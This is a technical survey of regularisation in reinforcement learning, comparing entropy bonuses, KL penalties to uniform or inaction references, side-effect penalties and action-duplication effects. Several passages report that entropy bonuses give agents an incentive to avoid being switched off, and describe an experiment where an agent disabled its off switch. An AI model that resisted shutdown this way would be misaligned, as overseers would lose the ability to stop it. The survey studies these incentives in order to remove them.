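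Another experiment shows a side effect on a bystander, a randomly moving pet that shares an arena with the agent. A lever in one corner opens or closes a fence that blocks only the pet. The lever gives the agent an extra action in that corner, so using it adds to the agent's action entropy. With no weight on the entropy of the next state, the agent left the fence open only about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time confined to one side. When next-state entropy had the same weight as action entropy, the agent almost always kept the fence open, because the pet's freedom to move then counted toward the objective.

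Maximizing action entropy, with or without next-state entropy, does not reward the agent for gaining information, so this behavior is not curiosity in the sense of wanting to learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a counterexample in which an agent can either read an unknown bit or trigger a random event, after which nothing more happens. Reading the bit reveals which of two worlds the agent is in but adds no transition entropy, while the random event teaches it nothing and adds ln 2. With equal weights on action and next-state entropy, the optimal agent reads the bit with probability 1/3 and triggers the random event with probability 2/3. With action entropy alone, it would choose each with probability 1/2.

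### When the task reward returns

Survival incentives matter in practice only if they persist alongside a task. We can check whether they do by changing the maintenance problem so that the controller can scrap the machine at no cost before each period, ending the run. Since running the machine always costs money, scrapping it immediately maximizes task reward. The table gives the value of running it for one more period in state 45 and then scrapping it, excluding any entropy from the scrapping decision. Scrapping now is worth zero, and one more period without repairs has a task reward of −0.90.

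| Temperature α | Value with entropy bonus | Value with KL charge to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.85 | −1.08 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −1.31 |
| 10 | 21.68 | −1.35 |

At α = 0.1 both controllers scrap the machine. At α = 1 the controller with the entropy bonus keeps it running, and would do so in any state up to 94 out of 100, because the bonus from having ten repair options exceeds the running costs. The KL controller scraps the machine at every α.

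In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) give independent evidence of the same effect, which they call "reward inflation". They built a chain of five positions in which every step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the far end, where the episode stops. A uniform policy over their action range has an entropy of about 0.7 nats. At a temperature of α = 0.2, this adds an entropy reward of 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 for each step it spends not finishing. Soft actor-critic with that fixed temperature hardly made any progress. With an automatically adjusted temperature, it eventually succeeded every time but needed more experience.

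They found the same pattern in a two-legged walking task, where the robot earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. Part-way through training, the robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground without moving. This let it collect entropy bonuses throughout most episodes, which now ran to their limit of 1,600 steps. The bonuses shrank soon afterwards as the temperature fell, but the robot took a long time to stop doing the splits.

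Yu and colleagues also report tasks where the effect is small or absent. When they removed the ending from the five-position chain, ordinary soft actor-critic did as well as their modified versions, as the theory predicts. On four standard locomotion tasks, three of which can end early, the learning curves were very close. The incentive can also reverse. When a narrow continuous policy has negative entropy, each further step lowers the agent's total entropy bonus, so it has a reason to finish early.

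### Two readings of unrewarded purpose

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their framework implicitly contains a "survival instinct", and they see this survival incentive as a strength because reward functions are hard to choose. A designer of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, could reward the weight of dust, its volume, energy efficiency or some mixture. Under their principle, the designer specifies only how the world works and which states are dead ends, and the agent finds its own subgoals. They also point out that animals' behaviour still varies after long practice. Mice make occasional random choices in simple tasks they know well, and adult songbirds vary their songs more when they sing alone than when they court. A theory of pure reward maximisation predicts that such variation disappears with learning.

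*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) similarly attributes the agent's apparent goals to the pursuit of long-term occupancy, which limits its tendency to maximize entropy at each step. This reasonably explains the four-room results, where the agent acts less randomly now so that it can act more randomly later.

The same results should concern a designer who wants a restrained agent. Even with no task reward, the agent avoids being stopped, gathers resources and favours states with many options. If an off switch leads to a state with only one available action, the agent values that state at zero. Entropy over a finite set of actions is never negative, so the agent values no other state below zero, and it values most of them far above it. An engineer who adds the entropy bonus only to improve exploration therefore also gives the agent an incentive to avoid being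 switched off.

How much the entropy bonus for survival matters depends on its size relative to the task's rewards. With nine actions and a discount factor of 0.99, surviving forever is worth 2.2 units of reward at a temperature of 0.01 and 44 units at a temperature of 0.2. If the task's rewards total hundreds of units, 2.2 is negligible but 44 may not be. The bonus can also lead the agent to prolong the episode only if its actions affect whether the episode ends, which they don't if an operator decides to stop it regardless of what it does.

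Subtracting α ln|A(s)| from the reward at every step turns the entropy bonus into a KL penalty and removes the incentive to prolong the episode. It introduces a smaller bias toward ending the episode early, because useful work usually requires departing from uniform and the penalty for doing so stops when the episode ends. In the table, the KL penalty at α = 1 makes one more period of running the machine without repairs worth 0.41 less than its task reward. Yu and colleagues instead recommend keeping the entropy term when choosing the current action but leaving it out of the estimates of future value. With no task reward, those estimates are zero everywhere and the agent acts uniformly. It then has no incentive to lengthen or shorten the episode, but like the random walker, it also has no incentive to leave anything alone.

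## How to compare a uniform reference with an inaction reference

With no task reward, an agent under a KL penalty follows its reference policy, so a uniform reference produces a random walker and an inaction reference produces an agent that mostly does nothing. When there is also a task reward, the penalty pulls the agent away from the task's optimum and toward whichever reference is used. Computing the penalty for the same behaviours under both references shows how these effects differ.

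### The same behaviours priced twice

The maintenance controller has ten actions, and the uniform reference gives each a probability of 0.1. For the inaction reference, suppose doing nothing has a probability of 0.91 and each of the nine repair levels has 0.01. The table gives the KL divergence per period, in nats.

| Behaviour | Uniform reference | Inaction reference |
|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 2.30 | 0.09 |
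| Always make a level 9 repair | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Choose all ten actions equally often | 0 | 1.85 |
| Do nothing nine times in ten, otherwise level 1 | 1.98 | 0.22 |
| Never do nothing, choose the nine repairs equally often | 0.11 | 2.41 |

Under the uniform reference, leaving the machine alone and overhauling it every period both incur a penalty of log 10, the highest possible. A controller that repairs at random every period incurs almost no penalty. Under the inaction reference, policies that seldom repair incur a smaller penalty than the random controller.

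A short formula explains the reversal. If a policy repairs with total probability m, its divergence from this inaction reference is

0.094 + 4.511m − H(π),

whereas its divergence from the uniform reference is 2.303 − H(π). The uniform charge depends on nothing but entropy, so it is a charge for determinism. The inaction charge adds a price of 4.51 nats per repair. It still contains the entropy term, though, so an inaction reference of this kind also pays for some randomness. The policy with zero charge repairs in 9% of periods, at a level chosen by lot.

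The two references lead to very different behaviour at moderate temperatures. In the last period, when every repair wastes money, the controller at α = 1 does nothing 15% of the time with the uniform reference and 94% of the time with the inaction reference. The inaction reference also discourages useful repairs. A particular repair must be worth 4.51α more than doing nothing before the controller is as likely to choose it as to do nothing.

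This inaction reference is crude because it penalizes a level 1 repair as much as a level 9 repair. A designer could instead assign different probabilities to different repair levels by hand. In some control problems, the physics of the system determines these probabilities.

### Linearly solvable control

Control theory has its own line of work in which the reference is the behaviour of the system when nobody steers it. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, set it out for discrete states in 2006, and the 2009 paper that supplied the maintenance example developed it further. The controller does not pick from a list of actions. It chooses the probability u(x′|x) of each next state directly, starting from the passive dynamics p(x′|x), the transition probabilities without control. The cost of a step is

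q(x) + KL( u(·|x) || p(·|x) ),

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x. In the 2006 paper Todorov reads the second term as a price. Before each transition the controller names the amount it will pay, or collect, for every possible next state, and the KL divergence is the payment it should expect to make.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. Completing the KL divergence, as in the derivation of the soft value, gives

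v(x) = q(x) − log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)).

This equation is awkward to solve because v appears inside an exponential. Todorov replaces v with the desirability z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is high where the remaining cost is low. Exponentiating both sides then gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′),

which is linear in the unknown z. A standard linear solver finds it in one pass, and the optimal transition probabilities are p(x′|x) z(x′), rescaled to sum to one. (With discounting, z appears on the right raised to the power of the discount factor, and the linearity is lost.)

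This can be tried on a system with two states, one with cost q = 1 and a goal with zero cost. From the first state, the uncontrolled system stays put or reaches the goal with equal probability. The goal has z = 1, so the first state has z = e⁻¹(0.5z + 0.5), which gives z = 0.225 and an expected total cost of 1.49. The best controller moves to the goal with probability 0.82 at each step. The expected total cost would be 2.00 without control, and 1 + log 2, or 1.69, if the controller forced the move.

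The biased coin has the same structure. Its optimal heads probability is 0.27 when the coin left alone comes up heads half the time. If it came up heads 90% of the time instead, the same cost and temperature would give a heads probability of 0.77. The controller would then mostly produce heads, even though heads is the costly outcome, because making heads rarer would increase the penalty for deviating from the reference by more than it would reduce the expected cost.

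### Gaussian noise and the energy of control

For continuous systems, Todorov considers motion with a natural drift, random noise of amplitude σ, and a control u that pushes in the same directions as the noise. After a short time h without control, the system's position has a Gaussian distribution. Control shifts the mean of this distribution without changing its variance. In one dimension, with the push scaled by B, the mean moves by hBu and the variance is hσ²B².

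The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. Here that is

(hBu)² / (2hσ²B²) = hu² / (2σ²).

This is the quadratic energy cost that engineers had long used in optimal control. It is zero when there is no push, and doubling the push quadruples it. In this case, the KL penalty depends only on the size of the intervention.

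The entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation s is ½ log(2πes²), which does not depend on the mean. A Gaussian motor torque with a standard deviation of 1 has an entropy of 1.42 nats whether its mean is 0 or 3, but its divergence from a reference with mean 0 and the same standard deviation is 0 when its mean is 0 and 4.5 nats when its mean is 3. An entropy bonus is therefore the same however hard the motor pushes, provided the pushing is equally noisy. Similarly, a narrow policy has the same divergence from a uniform reference on a bounded range wherever in that range the policy sits.

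This result depends on two conditions. First, the controller in Todorov's continuous problem can't narrow the noise, so the KL penalty never includes a term for precision. A neural network that outputs its own mean and standard deviation can narrow it. If the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a policy whose torque has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 incurs a penalty of 1.81 nats. Second, the penalty depends on the size of the noise. For a push of size 1 lasting one unit of time, it is 0.5 nats at σ = 1 and 50 nats at σ = 0.1. Todorov lists this coupling among the method's limitations and suggests raising the state costs to compensate.

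### When "passive" means uniform

In continuous problems, passive dynamics usually are the formal version of inaction. In discrete problems, however, Todorov writes that they "will usually be defined as a random walk". An uncontrolled walker on a grid then moves to each neighbouring square with equal probability, so the reference is uniform. In the 2006 paper, he notes the special case where all next states are equally likely before control is applied. The optimal transition probabilities are then proportional to exp(−v), with no reference term, and this same form identifies a uniform reference in soft Q-learning.

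A random walk is a physical description if the system would move that way with its controller disconnected. A particle suspended in a liquid roughly does. The condition of the maintained machine also changes at random when nobody repairs it, although it is much more likely to get worse than better. A wheeled robot with its motors off stays where it is, so its true passive dynamics put all the probability on staying. Under Todorov's rule that control can't create transitions with zero passive probability, the robot could then never move. Using a random walk as the robot's reference is a mathematical device to avoid this restriction.

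Todorov's shortest-path method uses a random walk purely as a computational device. Every state except the destination has a cost ρ, and the passive dynamics are a random walk on the graph. From a node with nine possible moves, the KL cost of a single move cannot exceed log 9, or 2.2 nats, so a large enough ρ outweighs it and v/ρ approaches the true path length. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, with ρ = 40, the method recovered every path length exactly after rounding down, and was about five times faster than dynamic programming. Any other passive dynamics with the same possible moves would give the same lengths in the limit. This suggests that one can check whether a reference is purely a computational device by swapping it for another with full support and seeing whether the answer changes.

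For the maintenance problem, Todorov solved for passive dynamics and state costs that reproduce the given costs of all ten actions, using a method detailed in his supplementary notes. He did not assume a random walk or use the machine's natural decay. If he had used the do-nothing transitions, each level of repair would have had a KL cost of 0.195 away from the ends of the scale, but the problem specifies 0.1. The fitted dynamics must therefore differ from those of a machine left unrepaired. The resulting policy was still only 0.9% worse than optimal, which supports the method.

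Later papers keep the vocabulary but move the reference back to actions. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical example, defines a default policy as the "uncontrolled way of acting" and penalises the KL divergence between the next-state distributions that the agent's policy and the default policy produce. If the default policy is uniform over the ten repair levels, the penalty is 0.47 nats for doing nothing and 0.47 nats for a level 9 repair. Among fixed actions, levels 4 and 5 have the lowest penalty, at 0.16 nats. An agent penalised for departing from "uncontrolled" behaviour may therefore be penalised for leaving a machine alone, depending on how the default policy is defined. There has been little guidance on how to choose that policy. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) remarks that the work that extended KL-penalised control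 to partly hidden states gave no systematic procedure for choosing the reference.

### Inaction baselines in side-effect research

A separate literature starts from the worry that an agent will damage things its reward doesn't mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the objective as

r(s,a) − β d(s; s′),

where s is the state that results from the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the deviation between them, and β is a weight. The designer chooses the baseline and the measure separately.

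The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it fails when anything else in the world moves. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. An agent that has to preserve the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it. Two of the three deviation measures that Krakovna and colleagues tried produced this interference.

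The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene, and all three measures came close to the best possible score.

The stepwise inaction baseline comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). It is what would have happened if the agent had replaced only its latest action with doing nothing. The agent is therefore penalized once for each action and never for doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline for the same two reasons.

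On its own, the stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an off switch that will end the run unless the agent disables it within two steps. Suppose we measure deviation by the reward the agent could collect by staying on, at one unit per step with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch lets the agent run forever instead of being shut down.

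An inaction rollout fixes this by using a model of the environment to run both branches forward with the agent doing nothing, then comparing them later. The agent is still running in one branch and has shut down in the other, so the penalty is large. Without rollouts, the agent in the experiments disabled the switch.

The deviation measures track different things. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Turner and colleagues measure how much the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals changes, in either direction. They drew these goals at random, and five were enough in a puzzle where a crate can get stuck in a corner.

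The argument for using inaction as a reference is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this idea to define two reference values. Baseline value is what the designer gets if no agent is deployed and people carry on as before. Orthogonal value is what the designer would get from a very simple trajectory unrelated to anyone's preferences, such as one that draws each state uniformly at random. The paper calls performance catastrophic to the degree that it falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value.

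In the grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state people have already put the grid in, and 3.7 comes from their later improvements. In the video game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, a uniformly drawn world would almost certainly contain no city.

There is some parallel with a uniform reference policy, but it is loose. A policy that is uniform over actions starts from the present state, so it destroys value only as fast as random actions can. That may take a long time in a gridworld but may happen quickly at the controls of a chemical plant.

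### Comparing states and charging for actions

An inaction baseline and an inaction reference share a word, but they measure different things. The maintenance problem allows three measurements of the same repair, all relative to doing nothing. The first is the KL charge on actions under the 0.91 reference. The second is a KL charge on next states, with the do-nothing transitions as passive dynamics. The third is the improvement in the machine's expected condition after one period, in points. (The last two columns assume a state away from the ends of the scale.)

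| Fixed action | KL on actions | KL on next states | Improvement in condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 1 repair | 4.61 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Level 9 repair | 4.61 | 1.76 | 7.2 |

The KL penalty on actions ignores their consequences. Suppose stepping left breaks a vase and stepping right does not. If the reference gives both steps the same probability, the KL penalty penalizes a policy equally for favoring either one. Comparing states can distinguish the two steps, provided the deviation measure registers broken vases. However, this comparison requires a model of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, while the KL penalty requires only the action's probabilities under the policy and the reference.

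The two references also differ in how long the penalty lasts. With the initial inaction baseline, it continues for as long as the world differs from how it would have been without the agent. A KL penalty on actions applies only when the agent takes the action, so an agent that smashes a machine in one move and then stands still is penalized for that move only once.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a test that applies to both references. Like the zero-reward test, it sets the task reward to zero, but it then checks whether any policy earns more than the baseline policy. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

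In the maintenance problem, the baseline policy is to do nothing. Under the uniform reference, it earns 2.30α less per period than acting at random, so the regulariser alone rewards the controller for interfering. Under the 0.91 reference, it earns 0.09α less than the best policy, which is still an incentive to interfere, though about 24 times smaller. Stepwise penalties like that of Turner and colleagues create no such incentive, because doing nothing incurs zero penalty and no policy can do better.

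### Undoing what the agent has done

The initial inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break, and reward the agent for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would break, so an intact vase keeps counting as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. This behaviour, which they call offsetting, appeared in their 2018 experiments with several deviation measures. The stepwise baseline removed it in every case, because it penalizes the agent for lifting the vase only at the step when the agent lifts it.

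However, a considerate person would do some offsetting. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With stepwise rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to running the baseline from the start of the episode.

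Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find neither solution satisfactory. If the baseline runs from the start, the designer has to reward the completed state enough to stop the agent from undoing its own work, and that reward may also outweigh real damage. Many tasks have no completed state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes also has a reason to resist being switched off. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, see merit in a compromise where the agent plans over a limited window and offsets effects only within it. The robot would then close the door, but it would not reverse changes made long ago that people may now rely on.

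A KL penalty on actions creates no offsetting incentive of either kind, because it doesn't take the state of the world into account. It does discourage tidying up. If the reference gives each intervention a probability of 0.01, closing the door incurs the same 4.61α penalty as opening it.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

If the driver of a moving car does nothing, the car crashes. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that an agent with a stepwise baseline might therefore conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) had already noticed a subtler fault. On a winding road the default outcome is always a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues add that the initial inaction baseline has the same problem, because the agent may take over a car that is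 already moving.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline policy represents what happens by default and need not be safe, since it is used to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. This is a fair answer for a penalty based on what the agent caused. It doesn't apply to a KL penalty, which pulls the agent's own behaviour towards the reference. With an inaction reference and a high temperature, an agent driving a car would let go of the wheel.

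The maintenance problem has a milder form of the same difficulty. Left alone, the machine worsens by an average of 3.1 points per period. Under uniformly random repairs, it improves by 0.5 points, because repairs help even when they are chosen at random. If the machine starts in state 45 and we ignore the ends of the scale, never repairing has a lower total cost than random repairs for the first 13 periods and a higher total cost from then on.

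The uniform reference is the better default, at least for the task's own costs, when the system decays by itself and most of the available actions help. The moving car doesn't fit this description, because a car steered uniformly at random also leaves the road. For that case, Krakovna and colleagues mention using a default such as following the road, which takes knowledge of the task to specify.

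### Finding a null action

Turner and colleagues assume that there is an action that does nothing, which is true in the maintenance problem. But for a robot arm holding a load, "doing nothing" could mean zero torque, which drops the load, or zero velocity, which holds it up. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2020 that some earlier work equates doing nothing with switching the agent off, which is hard to express as a policy if no available action does this.

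An inaction reference doesn't need a null action if it is used to compare states. Marklund and colleagues add to the environment a separate set of transition probabilities that apply when no agent is deployed. Todorov's formulation could also use these as its passive dynamics, because its penalty compares distributions over next states. A KL penalty on actions can't use them, because it needs a reference probability for every action the agent might take. A uniform reference needs only a list of the available actions, so nobody has to decide which of them counts as inaction.

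### Infinite charges and chaotic worlds

A deterministic inaction reference makes the penalty for any other action infinite, and the literature rules this out by assumption. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the default policy to give every action a nonzero probability, and *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) allows the agent only actions that its passive policy could take.

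The usual remedy is to leave a small probability ε for intervention. If nine repair levels share ε equally, each repair carries a penalty of 4.61 nats at ε = 0.09 and 9.10 nats at ε = 0.001. The penalty grows slowly as ε shrinks, which is convenient, but ε still determines the penalty for every intervention, so a designer has to choose it together with α.

Computing the penalty over next states can keep it finite without any ε. The neglected machine has some chance of moving to any condition that a repair could produce, so the penalty for a level 9 repair is finite, at 1.76 nats, even with deterministic inaction as the reference. This works only where the environment is noisy enough, which is not the case for the robot with its motors off.

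Noise also makes state comparisons difficult. Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic environment, any action soon leads to a world unlike the one that would have followed inaction. Every action then carries a heavy penalty, so the agent either does nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty's weight, acts with almost no constraint. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes under action and inaction instead of two particular histories, and in 2021 they knew of no penalty that did so.

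Todorov's cost already has that form for a single step, if the passive dynamics are those of doing nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley also used distributions in 2019, to score agents rather than train them. Their test environment follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which small changes spread unpredictably. They sample 1,000 states that follow the agent's run and 1,000 that follow a run without it, then measure the distance between the two sets. When the environment is random, even two runs without the agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, and this gap shrinks with larger samples.

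## How to test whether the number and labels of discrete actions change the policy

In the maintenance problem, the uniform reference assigns a probability of one in ten to doing nothing only because the designer also listed nine repair levels. We can test whether an objective depends on the list of actions by changing the list without changing the outcomes the agent can produce, then solving the problem again.

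1. Copy an action, giving the copy the same reward and the same transition probabilities as the original. If the list already contains such copies, merge them instead.
2. Solve for the optimal policy at the same temperature.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the labels that share an effect, and compare these totals with the totals from the original list.

An agent that maximises only reward passes this test. A copy of an action has the same value as the original, so adding it doesn't change the highest action value.

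### Splitting one action into five

With an entropy bonus and no task reward, an agent with two actions, stop and go, chooses each with probability 1/2. If "go" is split into five labels that all do the same thing, the agent chooses each of the six labels with probability 1/6, so it goes with probability 5/6.

When there is a task reward, k copies of an action multiply its odds by k, which is equivalent to adding α log k to its reward (1.61α for five copies). In a single decision, a KL penalty against a uniform reference gives the same result. The agent passes the test if the designer first assigns reference probabilities to effects, then divides each one among the labels that produce that effect. When the five "go" labels share a reference probability of 1/2, the agent again goes half the time.

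Duplicating the do-nothing action shifts a uniform reference toward inaction instead. If the maintenance controller's list had 91 labels for doing nothing and one for each of the nine repair levels, a uniform reference over the 100 labels would assign probability 0.91 to doing nothing and 0.01 to each repair level. This is the same as the inaction reference in the earlier comparison.

Real action lists contain copies of this kind by accident. *No Prior Mask* (Zhong, Yang and Zhao, 2024), which presents a method for removing redundant actions, includes grid worlds with seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and a no-op. When an empty-handed agent faces an empty square, pick up, drop and toggle do nothing, just like the no-op, so a uniform policy leaves the state unchanged 57% of the time.

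Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, looked for actions with identical effects in eight games from ProcGen, a benchmark of video games with automatically generated levels. Each game has 15 actions. Keshari sampled 400 states per game by random play, tried every action from a clone of each state, followed it with four no-ops, and compared the images, the rewards and whether the episode ended over those five steps. The number of distinct effects ranged from 4 to 11. Between 32% and 66% of the trained policies' entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects.

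This version of the test needs a simulator that can restore a state, and it can miss effects that appear after five steps. States from random play may also differ from those a trained agent reaches. Keshari suspects this made some merged groups too broad.

### Why more actions mean stronger regularisation

The policy depends on the action list in a second way, even when every action has a different effect. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, measure this dependence with the range of a regulariser, the gap between its highest and lowest values over all policies in a state. Negative entropy runs from −ln|A| for the uniform policy to 0 for a deterministic one, so its range is ln|A|. The KL divergence from uniform has the same range.

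Their proof that the range grows covers every regulariser that applies a strictly convex function f to each action's probability, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an increasing function. They assume that f(0) = f(1) = 0.

- A deterministic policy contains only zeros and ones, so its sum is zero however many actions there are. Convexity puts f below zero everywhere in between, which makes this the highest value.
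- The lowest value belongs to the uniform policy. If some uneven policy had the lowest value, shuffling its probabilities among the actions would give other policies with the same value, and averaging them all would give the uniform policy, which strict convexity places lower still.
- With n actions, the uniform policy's sum is n f(1/n). This is f(x)/x at x = 1/n, and convexity makes f(x)/x fall as x shrinks. The lowest value therefore drops as actions are added.

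For entropy, f(x) is x ln x, so f(x)/x is ln x and the lowest value is −ln n.

Their first toy problem shows how this affects a choice between two routes. From the starting state, the agent can go directly to the end or move to a second state, from which n actions lead to the end. Both first moves earn the same reward, later moves earn nothing, and there is no discounting, so an ordinary agent is indifferent between the routes.

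Under an entropy bonus, the second state has value α ln n because the agent can act at random there. The agent is therefore n times as likely to go through that state as to take the direct path, which has probability 1/(n+1). With n = 9, it takes the direct path one time in ten. Under a KL penalty to uniform, acting at random in the second state adds no bonus or penalty, so the two routes have equal value and the agent takes the direct path with probability 1/2 for every n.

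Under the KL penalty, the policy depends on how the choice is divided into stages. If the designer removes the second state and offers all ten paths in one decision, the direct path's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/10. Under the entropy bonus, it is 1/10 in both arrangements. Without discounting, then, splitting a choice into two stages changes the policy only under the KL penalty, while the number of options ahead matters only under the entropy bonus.

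The second toy problem has one exit and n actions that loop back to the same state, with reward r for every move. With no discounting, the entropy bonus makes the exit's probability 1 − n exp(r/α). If r = −3 and α = 1, an agent with one loop leaves with probability 0.95 at each decision. With 20 loops, it leaves with probability 0.004 and stays for 235 decisions on average. With 21 loops there is no finite solution, because choosing evenly among the loops earns an entropy bonus of ln 21, or 3.04, which exceeds the penalty of 3 for each move. The number of action labels therefore sets the size of the survival incentive. With a KL penalty relative to the uniform distribution instead, the exit probability is 0.95 for both 20 and 21 loops.

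### Dividing the regulariser by its range

Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing the regulariser by its range in each state and call the result decoupled. For entropy, this means replacing the temperature α with α/ln|A(s)|. A uniform policy then earns a bonus of exactly α in any state with at least two actions.

In the first toy problem, the second state now has value α for any n. The temperature in the starting state, which has two actions, is α/ln 2, so an advantage of α makes the second state twice as likely as the direct path, which has probability 1/3. In the problem with loops, the agent leaves almost immediately. More generally, in undiscounted problems with deterministic transitions, decoupled entropy has a finite solution if every reward is below −α.

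The formula is undefined for a state with a single action, because the range there is zero. A single action has no entropy, so the natural choice is to give that state no bonus. The direct path then has probability 1/2 when n = 1 and 1/3 when n = 2. Copying the one onward action once changes the policy, but further copies do not change it again.

Within a single decision, decoupling changes how strongly the agent pursues reward but still weights each label equally. The table reuses the stop and go example, with both methods set to a temperature of 1 when there are two labels.

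| Value of going minus value of stopping | P(go), one label | P(go), five labels, fixed temperature | P(go), five labels, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.648 | 0.274 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.931 | 0.985 |

In the first row, the decoupled agent hardly changes because the lower temperature happens to reduce the probability of going by about as much as the extra labels increase it. When the actions have equal value, temperature has no effect, and the extra labels raise the probability of going all the way to 5/6. When going is the better action, the lower temperature and the extra labels both increase its probability.

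Counting only distinct effects in the divisor doesn't solve this either. In the ProcGen game fruitbot, which has four distinct effects, the trained policy had an entropy of 2.08 nats over the 15 labels, or 150% of the intended maximum, ln 4. Keshari therefore recommends summing the probabilities of equivalent actions before computing the entropy. The entropy of fruitbot's policy then drops to about 0.8 nats, or 57% of the maximum.

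### The hypergrid and drug-design experiments

Mohammadpour and colleagues tested decoupling on an n-dimensional grid. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the opposite corner. Each of its 2n actions moves it one step up or down in one dimension, and moves that would leave the grid have no effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a temperature of 0.4, soft Q-learning took a very long time to reach the goal when the grid had more than six dimensions, while the decoupled version stayed fairly close to the shortest path.

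The threshold occurs where the entropy bonus exceeds the penalty for each step. In n dimensions, a uniformly random policy receives a bonus of 0.4 ln(2n) per step, which is 0.99 in six dimensions and 1.06 in seven. Beyond six dimensions, the agent therefore gains by never reaching the goal. The decoupled bonus cannot exceed 0.4 in any number of dimensions.

The comparison makes decoupling look somewhat better than it is, because in seven dimensions it runs at a temperature of 0.15 instead of 0.4, and a designer could have lowered the temperature by hand. Mohammadpour and colleagues accept this for problems where every state has the same number of actions, but they consider retuning undesirable when one setting has to serve a whole benchmark. No single temperature works when the number of actions varies between states.

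Their drug-design experiment has this property. The agent builds a molecule by attaching fragments one at a time and can stop whenever the molecule is valid. Its reward comes from a model that predicts how strongly the molecule reacts with a target, and the aim is to find a varied set of high-scoring molecules. They compared ordinary and decoupled soft Q-learning, both at a fixed temperature, with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce objects with probability proportional to their scores.

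The decoupled version had a higher median reward than the other two throughout training and found many dissimilar high-scoring molecules. Mohammadpour and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ordinary soft Q-learning to its preference for "hub" states with many available actions. Earlier researchers had left soft Q-learning out of this comparison because it was unstable and favoured large molecules. Decoupling resolved both problems, which is good evidence that the varying number of actions had caused them.

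Molecule building also produces duplicates that the copying test wouldn't detect if applied to one decision at a time. In an example from *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024), an agent can build three molecules, one of them in two different orders. If all three have the same score, an entropy bonus makes the four assembly orders equally likely, so the molecule with two orders appears half the time instead of a third. Decoupling doesn't help, because every choice in the example has two options.

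Deleu and colleagues generalise a remedy that lowers the reward according to the number of routes to a state. It assigns a probability to each way of arriving at the state and adds α times the logarithm of that probability to the reward. Giving each of the two orders probability 1/2 lowers the reward on both by 0.69α, which makes the three molecules equally likely. The method requires knowing which states lead into each state.

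Similar counting errors occur within a single step when the agent builds a graph. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) gives an example where attaching a new node to any of three existing nodes produces the same graph, so a GFlowNet that treats the three actions as distinct assigns that step three times the correct weight. The paper corrects this by enumerating the equivalent actions and summing their probabilities. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) avoids enumerating them at each step by using the number of ways to relabel each graph's nodes without changing the graph.

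### Rewarding the entropy of next states

In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) replace action entropy with the entropy of the next state, which they call transition entropy. If each action has a deterministic outcome, this equals the entropy of the action distribution after merging equivalent labels. The agent with one "stop" label and five "go" labels therefore goes half the time, as it did before "go" was split into five labels.

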